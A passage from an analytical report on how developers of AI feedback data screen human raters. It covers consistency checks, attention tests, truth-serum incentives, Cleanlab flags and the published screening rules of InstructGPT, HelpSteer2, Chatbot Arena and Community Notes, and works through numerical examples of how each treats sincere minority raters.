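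Both figures probably overstate the instability. In PRISM, the first step matched prompts but not replies. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in Ghafouri and colleagues' main list, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical replies. In the others, the rater may have liked one reply better. They also report 136 of 683 pairs (20%) as inconsistent in the main analysis but 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) in an appendix, at the same similarity threshold. The median of 56.4% fits the larger pool.

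In PluriHarms, the near-matches came from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the team meant one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should score them differently. Of the 240 differences counted as inconsistent, 106 came from these four pairs and went in the direction the team expected.

The remaining three pairs are better evidence. A single researcher judged the prompts in each pair equivalent in meaning, yet a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Gaps this large occurred 5% of the time for a harmless pair about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% of the time for the reactor pair, so wording mattered more on some subjects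 than on others.

For the temporal test, the team narrowed PRISM to 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

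The team selected the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so they don't indicate how often people change their minds about identical replies. Only four of the cases involved contested values, the subject that matters most for minority preferences. A large change in a score also would not necessarily change which of two replies a person prefers. Someone who scores a reply at 87 and later at 54 may prefer it to a bad alternative both times.

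### Filtering on consistency also changes the result

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what would happen if a developer kept only the more consistent raters. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random groups of the same rater's scores.

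A ratio of 1 means that the scores within a theme vary as much as a random selection would. Most raters averaged below 1. The filtering threshold, given in the appendix, was the median, so the filter removed half the raters, not just a few extreme cases.

The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The team also drew samples of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with a score of 50 as the cutoff. They report that filtering flipped the result for 18.6% of prompts.

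The appendix compares each half with the full pool and finds smaller differences. The voting result changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the analysis covered all 150 prompts, those are 11% and 7%, which add up to roughly the headline figure. These figures are hard to interpret because Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many close votes would flip between two random halves.

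The ratio may also reflect how strict a rater is rather than how stable their answers are. Suppose nine prompts have harm levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and the top five share a theme. A strict rater gives 100 to everything at 0.4 or above and 0 to the rest, so all five scores in the theme are 100 and the ratio is zero. A more lenient rater gives 100 only from 0.7 upward, so the scores in the theme are 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100, and the ratio is above 1. Each rater would repeat their own scores if asked again, but a filter on the ratio would remove the lenient one. Li and colleagues wrote prompts at graded levels of harm, so some of the link between leniency and "inconsistency" could arise this way.

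Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency. In the team's statistical model, the theme accounted for more than four times as much variation as differences between raters did. A consistency filter would therefore probably not single out an age or ethnic group, but it could still single out people with a particular opinion about harm, as the 13.2-point difference suggests.

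Consistency checks are therefore more useful for deciding to keep a dissenting rater than for deciding to remove one. If an agreement filter flags someone who then gives the same answers on repeated and reworded pairs, the developer has good reason to reject random error as the explanation. Inconsistency is weaker evidence for random error, because a person with a mild but sincere preference who picks one answer 75% of the time would match themselves on only 62.5% of repeats. No one has shown that removing inconsistent raters produces better models, and Ghafouri and colleagues call the effect on reward models an open question.

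Raters can also pass the test without reporting their real preferences. A saboteur only has to apply the same false preferences each time. If a company paid bonuses for consistency, raters could earn them by following a simple rule, such as choosing the longer answer.

### Test questions and response times

Developers often mix in test questions with known answers, also called attention checks, to measure whether a rater is reading the material. These require a few extra judgments per person and catch random spammers well. Suppose attentive raters get each test question right 95% of the time and the noisy rater, who pays attention to 40% of items, gets 68% right. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, 99% of attentive raters pass, compared with 33% of noisy raters and 5% of random spammers.

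That works for minority raters only if everyone agrees on the answers. If three of the ten questions are contested pairs and the answer key follows the majority, a minority rater also gets 68% right on average but has only a 10% chance of passing. Minority raters pass less often than the noisy raters because they usually get all three contested questions "wrong", and the pass mark allows only two mistakes. In DICES-350, a safety expert and the majority of raters disagreed on about a third of the conversations, so any answer key would have needed great care.

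Saboteurs can pass attention checks by answering the obvious questions honestly. Passing is also weak evidence of how settled someone's views on harder subjects are. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistent ratings persisted among people who passed attention checks, although they don't give a breakdown.

Response times are easy to record and can reveal a spammer who answers faster than anyone could read, but they miss one who waits before clicking, a tired rater who works slowly and a patient saboteur. A fast choice may also come from a quick reader or an easy pair. Suspicious speed was one reason for flagging raters in DICES-350, and most of the flagged raters passed agreement filters. Timing may therefore add information, but nobody independently confirmed that the fast raters were careless. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing unusually fast answers, which is safer than deleting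 them automatically.

### Written explanations and a second look

Asking raters for reasons gives a developer more to examine. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used written explanations to separate errors from legitimate differences in a language task. Four raters read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could choose more than one label and wrote a sentence explaining each. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it.

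A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it later rejected their own explanation. In one item, the first statement was that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for an insert, and the second was that inserts could cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because 5 cents isn't $5. Two colleagues accepted that explanation, but the rater later rejected it, presumably after noticing that a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum.

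Raters rejected 11% of their own explanations. But for the "left open" label alone, they still accepted 92 of their own explanations that most of the other raters rejected. A majority vote would have counted these as mistakes.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used the results to test whether an unpopular label is likely to be an error. They ranked the 878 labels from least to most often chosen by raters. Of the first 100, 42 were errors by their authors' own account, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. Rarity is thus a warning sign, but at least one author still stood by each of the other 58. Ranking the labels by colleagues' judgments of the explanations was only slightly better, with 47 errors in the top 100, and GPT-4's ranking had 46.

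Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the same data and found that whether raters disagreed with the consensus depended mainly on the item, while whether they later rejected their own labels depended almost entirely on the rater. The odds of disagreement were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. This supports treating disagreement and self-rejection as separate signals, although with only four raters the size of the difference is uncertain. A rater who rejects many of their own labels may have been careless the first time or unusually strict the second.

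The procedure is slow. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per item for all four raters combined. It can catch a noisy rater's slips, and having to write reasons may deter or expose spammers, unless they use a chatbot. But a saboteur can write a plausible reason and approve it later. The four raters were trained and well motivated, and the task concerned the meaning of sentences. Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect the method to work elsewhere but have not tried it, so its value for judging sincere moral or political preferences is unknown.

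### Predicting other people's answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, tries to make honesty pay when there is no correct answer to check. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. In the two-answer version that *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) describes, the prediction is the percentage of other people who will agree. As *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) explains, people earn points for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that is "surprisingly common", meaning more popular than people predicted. In simplified form, the points for an answer are

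ln(actual share / average predicted share).

An answer that 50% choose after an average prediction of 25% earns ln 2 = 0.69.

On a contested pair in the example, 32% of choices go to the minority's answer. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so the minority raters might predict 40% for that answer and the majority raters 15%, which gives an average prediction of 20%. The minority's answer then scores ln(0.32/0.20) = 0.47 and the majority's scores ln(0.68/0.80) = −0.16, so a minority rater who had hidden their view to fit in would have lost points.

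A majority rater who knew these numbers in advance could gain by switching to the minority's answer. The theory assumes that people don't know the numbers and treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Under its assumptions, each person can expect to earn the most by telling the truth if everyone else does too.

The serum gives careless raters a reason to pay attention and removes the reward for copying the majority. It does little to deter a saboteur who cares more about changing the AI system than about the bonus. It also requires an extra question for every pair and enough people judging the same pair to make the shares meaningful.

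The points depend on the whole group's answers, so they don't show directly whether a particular person lied. In 2019, Radas and Prelec proposed a more direct use, identifying credible survey respondents from their predictions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) cites that work and a registered report on the serum, so researchers have taken the serum beyond theory. But surveys are quite different from paid comparisons of AI answers, and raters may not respond to such an indirect incentive the way the theorem assumes.

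*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses Prelec's score to train a language model, notes his finding that the advantage of honesty shrinks toward zero when people give the same answer for different reasons, or when everyone already knows how opinion divides. On a dispute as familiar as abortion, many raters may have a fair idea of the split, so the score would offer them little reward for an honest answer.

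## Who disagrees, and on which comparisons

A developer can repeat questions and ask for written reasons to help judge dissenting raters one at a time. Before paying for these checks, the developer may want to know how much of the disagreement in ordinary feedback data is error, and whether the rest is concentrated among particular raters or topics.

### What raters disagreed about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and reported a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the team treated the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference. A pair counted as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless every rater reported a tie or a slight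 preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The team also restored the high-disagreement pairs that the original release of HelpSteer2 had left out.

These percentages alone don't show that raters want different things. Suppose four majority raters from the example judge the same pairs, and each picks the better answer 80% of the time. Even though their preferences are identical, all four would agree on only 41% of the pairs, and mistakes would cause disagreement on the other 59%.

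Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement by reading the pairs. They drew up ten categories from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 more from each, agreeing moderately well. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
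| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the AI system is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

For example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and raters disagreed about which was better.

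The last row covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, which some raters miss and others consider minor. It doesn't measure the share of rater error. Rater error may also be hidden in the other rows, because the team inferred the causes of disagreement from the pairs themselves. A tired rater who clicked the wrong button on the necklace pair would appear to like short answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, with factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influencing over 75% of them. The pairs gave raters sensible reasons to differ, but the study didn't measure how many raters differed for those reasons.

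On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. These pairs are better evidence of real disagreement than pairs with weaker preferences, because a rater who sees a large difference between two answers is less likely to pick the wrong one by accident.

MultiPref includes prompts from a collection meant to test whether an AI system avoids harm, which probably explains why safety and refusals caused many disputes there and few in HelpSteer2. Length was the most common cause of disputes in both datasets. A filter that removes dissenters from data like these would mostly remove opinions about style, and fewer about what an AI system should refuse to do.

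### How reward models scored the divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, using either the raters' combined verdict on each pair or each rater's separate judgment. One model, trained to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when no rater rejected the majority's choice. The average gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs, 1.34 on strongly divided ones, and 0.86 where most raters had called a tie. The model thus scored answers that split the raters almost as far apart as answers on which they agreed.

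Training on every rater's judgment made the models less decisive on all pairs. On MultiPref, the average probability that a Bradley–Terry model gave its favored answer on agreed pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.67. The size of the gap still didn't show which pairs were divided. In theory, this training should help, since ordinary pooling reduces the gap on contested pairs in the example to 54% of the gap on shared pairs.

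The team measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random pair of answers that raters disagreed on gets a smaller reward gap than a random pair they agreed on. The Bradley–Terry models trained on every judgment scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Unlike the theoretical fit, a real reward model has to predict from the text whether an answer will divide people.

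The team's alternative model gives each answer an average score and a spread. A wide spread means raters are likely to differ about the answer. The model learns both numbers by fitting the shares of raters who reported ties, slight preferences and significant preferences. On MultiPref, it matched the best Bradley–Terry model at predicting individual choices, with 66% accuracy, and had an AUROC of 0.62. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicted the whole range of scores had an AUROC of 0.65.

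These results are modest, but they suggest that some of the disagreement depends on the content of the answers, not just on rater error. If slips caused all the disagreement, it would be concentrated on pairs of nearly equal quality, and a small score gap would predict it well. The gap predicted disagreement no better than guessing, while the models that learned about spread did better.

Automatic judges have the same weakness as ordinary reward models. A language-model judge named a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. Zhang and colleagues also used their model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real user requests. On 21 of them, some AI systems answered and others refused, and in all 21 cases WildBench's judge preferred the systems that answered. Automatic judges also evaluated R3M and RE-PO, so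 both could score well even if they suppressed a minority preference.

### What a Cleanlab flag means

Many datasets have only one judgment per pair, so a developer can't count disagreements and may turn to software that looks for suspicious labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran one such program, Cleanlab, on five feedback datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. It flagged 3.58% of HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, but 38.97% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. It flagged the most, 47.77%, in SHP, a dataset built from votes on Reddit. Pan and colleagues describe these rates as ranging from minor discrepancies to severe corruption.

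Cleanlab uses a method called confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. In its basic form, it has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and use it to predict the labels of the rest, rotating the parts so that the classifier never predicts a label it has already seen.
2. For each label, average the probabilities that the classifier gave it on the examples that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
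3. Flag an example if the classifier gives a different label a probability above that label's threshold.

Suppose a classifier perfectly learns the pooled choices of the 100 raters in the example. It gives the more popular answer a probability of 0.80 on shared pairs and 0.68 on contested ones. Both exceed the calculated threshold of 0.65, so Cleanlab flags every choice of the less popular answer, or 23.6% of all comparisons. A fifth of these flagged choices come from minority raters who chose the answer they wanted. When minority raters choose the majority's answer by mistake on a contested pair, Cleanlab does not flag the error.

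A flag therefore means that a label conflicts with the predictions of a model fitted to everyone's labels. The label may be a mistake, the person may differ from most others, or the model may be poor.

A poor fit between method and data could explain much of the difference between HH-RLHF and HelpSteer. Pan and colleagues use models that classify one answer at a time, while HH-RLHF records only which of two answers a rater preferred. Their 321,600 samples are about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset's training set, so the samples are probably single answers marked as chosen or rejected. A good answer that lost to a better one would then be labeled "rejected", and a classifier given only the losing answer could not predict that label. If a classifier learned nothing, its predictions would fall on either side of the thresholds regardless of the labels, and Cleanlab would flag about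 half the samples. The rate for SHP is close to that. HelpSteer's raters scored each answer for its own helpfulness, which is much easier to predict from a single answer.

A low rate doesn't mean that raters agree, either. Cleanlab flagged few HelpSteer samples, yet raters diverged on 24% of pairs in its successor.

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, discards a share of samples equal to the flag rate, choosing those whose labels conflict with the labels of similar answers. When the team reversed 20% of the labels in three datasets, SelectiveRM predicted the original labels better than ordinary training did. On HelpSteer, the average squared error fell from 0.083 to 0.063. This is good evidence that the method removes random errors. But all three datasets had low flag rates, and on HH-RLHF the same rule would discard about 125,000 samples. SelectiveRM also assumes that correct labels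 match those of similar answers, which isn't true of a sincere minority's choices on contested pairs.

### Raters who accept more than one answer

Making raters choose a single answer can also make them look more opposed than they are. The Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues avoided this by showing raters answers from three AI models to each question and letting them accept any number. Raters accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. If two such raters had to choose only one, they could choose differently without either objecting to the other's choice, and a filter would count this as disagreement.

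Chua and colleagues also conclude from the study that keeping only one winner per question hides broad support for the losing answers. Answers labeled A won 57 of the 107 questions, B won 36 and C won 14. Yet at least two of the three raters accepted answer A on 79 questions, B on 80 and C on 73. Part of A's lead in wins may come from how ties were broken. On 44 questions, no single answer had the most acceptances. The paper allows any rule for breaking ties, and one that followed alphabetical order would favor A.

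Under a stricter test, Chua and colleagues also found that all three raters accepted at least two of the same answers on 21% of questions. Raters who accepted answers at random, at the same overall rate, would do so on about 18%. Some losing answers were acceptable to only two of the three raters. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three accepted practical advice about office life, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between the national language and business customs. A developer who asks raters which answers are acceptable, as well as which is best, can tell a mild preference from an objection.

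### Agreement within and between groups

Disagreement may also follow group lines. *GRASP* (2023) describes a way to test this by dividing how much a group's members agree with one another by how much they agree with outsiders. The ratio measures how strongly the group shares a perspective, and a value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

In the example, the ratio of kappa within a group to kappa with the majority separates minority raters from noisy ones. Two minority raters have a kappa of 0.36 with each other and 0.14 with a majority rater, a ratio of 2.5. Noisy raters have a kappa of 0.06 with each other and 0.14 with the majority, a ratio of 0.4.

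A small group can get a high ratio by luck, so a standard check is to shuffle the group labels among the raters many times and recalculate the ratio each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled ratios are as high as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated groups should still expect about one to pass this test by luck.

*GRASP* found no association for age or gender groups taken alone in the DICES-350 safety ratings. When it combined gender with race, it found that White men agreed with one another most and Asian women least, and that gender accounted for much of what had looked like a difference between races. In a second dataset, on offensive language, most regional groups had significant associations. Raters from the Chinese cultural sphere as a whole did not, but those over 50 within it agreed strongly. Broad categories can therefore hide groups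 that finer ones reveal, although finer categories also have fewer raters in each group.

Low agreement within a group does not mean its raters are careless. Suppose again that the 100 raters are 50 women and 50 men, and that 16 of the women and 4 of the men hold the minority preference. The ratio is 1.15 for the men and 0.93 for the women. The women agree less with one another because their preferences are more divided, not because they make more mistakes. A developer who discounted the women's ratings as unreliable would be discounting the group that includes 16 of the 20 raters who hold the minority preference.

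### Why group labels predict individuals poorly

In the same example, 32% of women and 8% of men hold the minority preference. Most women still prefer the majority's answer, so that remains the best guess for any one woman. Knowing each rater's gender changes none of the 100 guesses, and 80 are right either way. Inferring what a person thinks from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

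In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger, Cimiano and Hovy used real ratings of toxic comments to test whether knowing raters' demographic groups helps predict their individual judgments. Adding components for these groups to models of individual raters didn't significantly improve the predictions. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and another team trained language models on five rating tasks with the raters' demographic profiles. The profiles did improve predictions, but mostly because the models learned the rating patterns of particular people, and they learned little about what people with the same characteristics had in common.

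These findings are compatible with those of *GRASP*, which concern groups' average agreement. Labels can be more useful when a question concerns the groups themselves. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians split 49% to 48% over whether to keep privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous peoples. Among Malay respondents, 73% favored keeping them, while 65% of East Malaysians favored equal treatment. Ethnicity and region help predict opinions here, but guesses based on them would still be wrong for about a quarter of Malay respondents and up to a third of East Malaysians. Few comparisons of AI answers are so closely tied to ethnicity, and most of the disputes Zhang and colleagues found were about matters like length.

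A rater's earlier choices are often a better guide to their preferences than demographic labels. In the example, checking which group's answer a rater chose more often across five contested pairs assigns them to the right group 94% of the time. About 17 randomly chosen pairs would contain five contested ones on average. However, the developer must first work out which pairs are contested, and a group found this way may share a bad habit instead of a preference. Demographic labels are still useful for checking whether a filter removes raters from one section of the population more often than others.

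### How many raters it takes to see a minority

Nobody can detect a minority preference on a pair that no minority rater has judged. If 20% of a large pool of raters belong to the minority and five raters are drawn at random, the chance that all five are from the majority is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The table gives the chance for other numbers of raters and for a smaller minority.

| Raters per item | 20% minority absent | 10% minority absent |
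|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% |
| 14 | 4% | 23% |
| 29 | 0.2% | 5% |

Identifying a contested pair takes more than having a minority rater present. In the example, 80% of choices go to the more popular answer on a shared pair and 68% on a contested one. Determining which kind a single pair is takes about 96 raters, if the test has a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Developers who can't get that many raters per pair have to combine evidence from many pairs.

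In *Forest vs Tree* (2025, published at a conference in 2026), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied tests that compare two AI models against human ratings. They asked how to balance the number of items against the number of raters per item when the total number of ratings is fixed. They simulated human ratings with the same general pattern as five real datasets, along with two models, one that answered as people did and one that gave partly random answers. They then checked how many ratings it took to detect that the second model was worse.

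The best split between items and raters per item depended on how the test measured success. If a model only had to match the most common human answer, one rater per item was often best. For DICES-350, that approach needed 1,000 ratings in total. If the model had to match the share of people who gave each answer, 500 ratings were enough, with 80 raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026) write in their summary of the research, *Building better AI benchmarks*, that one to five raters per item are often too few and that developers often need more than ten. That advice applies to tests that measure the range of opinion. A test based on the most common answer ignores a minority however many raters there are. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) similarly found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make better use of a fixed budget.

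The most efficient design may be a poor way to find minority preferences. With 500 ratings and 80 raters per item, the test covers only about six conversations, which is enough to detect a simulated model that is equally flawed everywhere but too few to cover the subjects on which people disagree. On DICES-350, Pandita and colleagues also got their most precise estimates of the difference between the models with only seven raters per item. They haven't checked their recommendations against newly collected ratings.

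The simulation also assumed that different people rated each item. In practice, the same people rate many items and bring the same leanings to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* and found that tests usually needed more ratings. On one measure for DICES-350, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100. For a dataset of toxic comments that people had rated in batches of 20, some tests needed five times as many ratings.

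Reusing raters matters even more for small groups. If a new set of five people judges each pair, a 20% minority is missing from about a third of the pairs. If the same five people judge every pair, the minority has about a one-in-three chance of being missing from the whole dataset.

A developer with a large pool could reduce the problem without buying more ratings. All raters would first judge the same small set of pairs, and the developer would group them by their choices. Each later pair would go to four majority raters and one minority rater. Since the minority makes up a fifth of the pool and fills a fifth of the places, nobody does extra work. If the grouping is right, every pair gets a minority rater, although that rater's choice will still be a mistake a fifth of the time.

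## How working feedback systems screen their raters

A developer can assign minority raters to pairs only if its screening lets them into the pool and keeps them there. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, names agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as standard screening criteria. Liu and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, say that industry quality control relies heavily on checks by experts.

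Both criteria count against a sincere dissenter, but how much depends on the exact rule. Four systems have published their rules in enough detail to calculate how much. None of their operators measured what happened to sincere dissenters, so the calculations below are inferences from the rules, applied to the example of 80 majority and 20 minority raters.

### InstructGPT tested candidates before hiring them

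InstructGPT was an early language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 raters through Upwork and Scale AI, two suppliers of contract workers. It chose them from a larger pool by four criteria:

1. How often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to cause strong negative feelings.
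2. How often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of answers.
3. How well they replied to sensitive prompts themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7.
4. Which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech.

The team used soft cutoffs of 75% for the first two criteria and 6 out of 7 for the third, then made the final choice subjectively. The team wanted raters who would notice harmful answers and respect the preferences of different groups. OpenAI used the fourth criterion to try to broaden the pool, because it couldn't legally hire by demographic group.

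Suppose the ranking test has 40 pairs, 12 of them contested, and the researchers always pick the majority's preferred answer. In the example, a strict 75% cutoff for agreement with the researchers would pass 84% of majority raters and 3% of minority raters. If the researchers shared the minority's preferences, the percentages would swap, because the test measures agreement with the researchers. The InstructGPT team acknowledges that the model partly reflects the team's own preferences.

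Screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually like-minded group. The selected raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for raters OpenAI hired without the test. The two groups may have judged different answers, so the lower rate doesn't show that screening increased disagreement.

The team also divided its selected raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. This suggests the selected raters had fairly similar preferences overall. But they had all passed the same screening, so the result provides little evidence about the candidates OpenAI rejected.

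Disagreement among the selected raters is also hard to detect, because OpenAI saved money by having only one rater judge most comparisons. That rater ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons, all reflecting one person's taste. The team notes that using several raters per comparison would have helped reveal disagreement. It adds that when a text particularly affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that group.

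### HelpSteer2 kept the three closest ratings

NVIDIA screened ratings item by item for HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 raters in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Three raters scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters scored it, and NVIDIA kept the three sets of scores that agreed most. Answers had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about a fifth needed the extra two.

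Scale AI then removed ratings from people whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Next, NVIDIA dropped every prompt for which the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Altogether, the two companies discarded about half of the ratings they had collected.

Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid training the reward model on noisy data, but they recognised that some differences come from personal preference, so they chose the 2-point limit as a compromise. The limit allows mild disagreement. If two raters give an answer 4 and a third gives it 2, all three scores stay in the dataset.

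Strong dissent usually disappears from the dataset. Suppose 20% of raters would give a certain answer 1, the rest would give it 4, and nobody makes mistakes. The first three raters all come from the majority 51% of the time and from the minority 1% of the time. In the other 48% of cases, two more raters join, and the three closest scores are kept, which come from whichever group has at least three of the five raters. The dataset ends up with three majority scores 94% of the time and three minority scores 6% of the time. The minority's share of the ratings therefore falls from 20% to 6%, and the scores for each answer look unanimous.

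Scale AI's filter for low agreement had another weakness. Wang and colleagues mention that with 1,000 raters, any two people rarely scored many of the same items, so Scale AI would have had little chance of noticing that minority raters agreed with one another. However, at least two people reviewed every rating, and they could have caught mistakes by reading the answers, which is fairer to dissenters than counting disagreements.

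Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a kappa that penalises large gaps between scores more heavily, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the companies clarified the instructions and removed ratings, and to 0.791 after the last filter. Clearer instructions probably helped, but removing scores that disagree also raises kappa automatically.

A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. The same model trained on the older HelpSteer scored 66.1%. HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, stronger answers and more raters, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filters contributed. RewardBench has one fixed correct choice per question, so it can't show whether a reward model lost a minority's preferences.

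### Chatbot Arena tested whether a user's votes were unusual

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. By January 2024, it had collected about 243,000 conversations from 90,000 users. Anonymous volunteers can't take a hiring test, so the operators looked for suspicious users by examining their votes.

The test in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compares each new vote with past votes on the same two models. Each pair lists its models in a fixed order, and a vote counts as 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. If n people have voted on the pair before, the new vote gets the value

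p = (1 + number of past votes at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

A small p means that few people voted that way. After j votes, the test combines a user's values into

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_j).

If a user's votes are like everyone else's, M should seldom exceed a threshold taken from the chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. The operators check M at five random points in a user's first 100 votes, so that nobody can plan around the checks. They flag the user if M exceeds the threshold at any check, and they divide the allowed false alarm rate, α, among the five checks.

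To measure the test's accuracy, the operators hand-picked 25 anomalous users, such as people who had typed "hi" 100 times, and 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each. With α = 0.1, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous users and 1 of the ordinary ones. *Chatbot Arena* reports a true positive rate of 90%, but these counts give 52%. The 90% figure is close to the share of flagged users who were anomalous, 13 of 14.

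On a site with few anomalous users, a much smaller share of the flagged users would be anomalous. If 50 of every 1,000 users were anomalous, the same rates would flag 26 of them and 38 ordinary users. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from one false alarm among only 25 people, and the operators didn't select any of the 25 for having unusual tastes.

The formula also gives p = 1 to every vote for the first model when votes can only be 0 or 1, so those votes add nothing to M, however unpopular that model is. The table shows how much each rater in the example would add to M per vote on average. It treats each pair of answers as a pair of models and assumes that the more popular one is listed second half the time.

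| Rater | Average added to M per vote |
|---|---|
| Majority rater | 0.51 |
| Minority rater | 0.65 |
| Noisy rater | 0.73 |
| Spammer (random) | 0.87 |
| Adversarial rater | 1.23 |

The minority rater is closer to the majority than the noisy rater is, which is sensible. But the threshold after 50 votes is about 131, or 2.6 per vote, so the test would almost never flag any of these raters, including the noisy one. Arena's real votes must have been more lopsided than those in the example, since the test flagged half of the anomalous users.

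A user can also look unusual because of the questions they ask. GPT-4 beat a weaker model, Llama 2, on 97% of sample questions about programming games in Python but on only 53% of those about films. The test pools votes on the same two models across all questions, so someone who asks mainly about films would vote for Llama 2 more often than past votes predict.

The operators had graduate students check 160 of the site's comparisons, looking up facts where necessary. These experts still disagreed with each other on 10% to 21% of the comparisons, mostly because the question had no single correct answer. Ordinary users agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time. A few unusual votes are therefore weak evidence of bad faith. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, has adopted the same test.

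### Community Notes looks for agreement across viewpoints

On the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. The notes aren't AI answers, but the system has to separate careless or hostile raters from sincere dissenters on a large scale. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explained the method when X was still called Twitter. It predicts each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

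μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. The method is called matrix factorisation because it reduces a large table of raters and notes to these few numbers, which it learns from the ratings alone.

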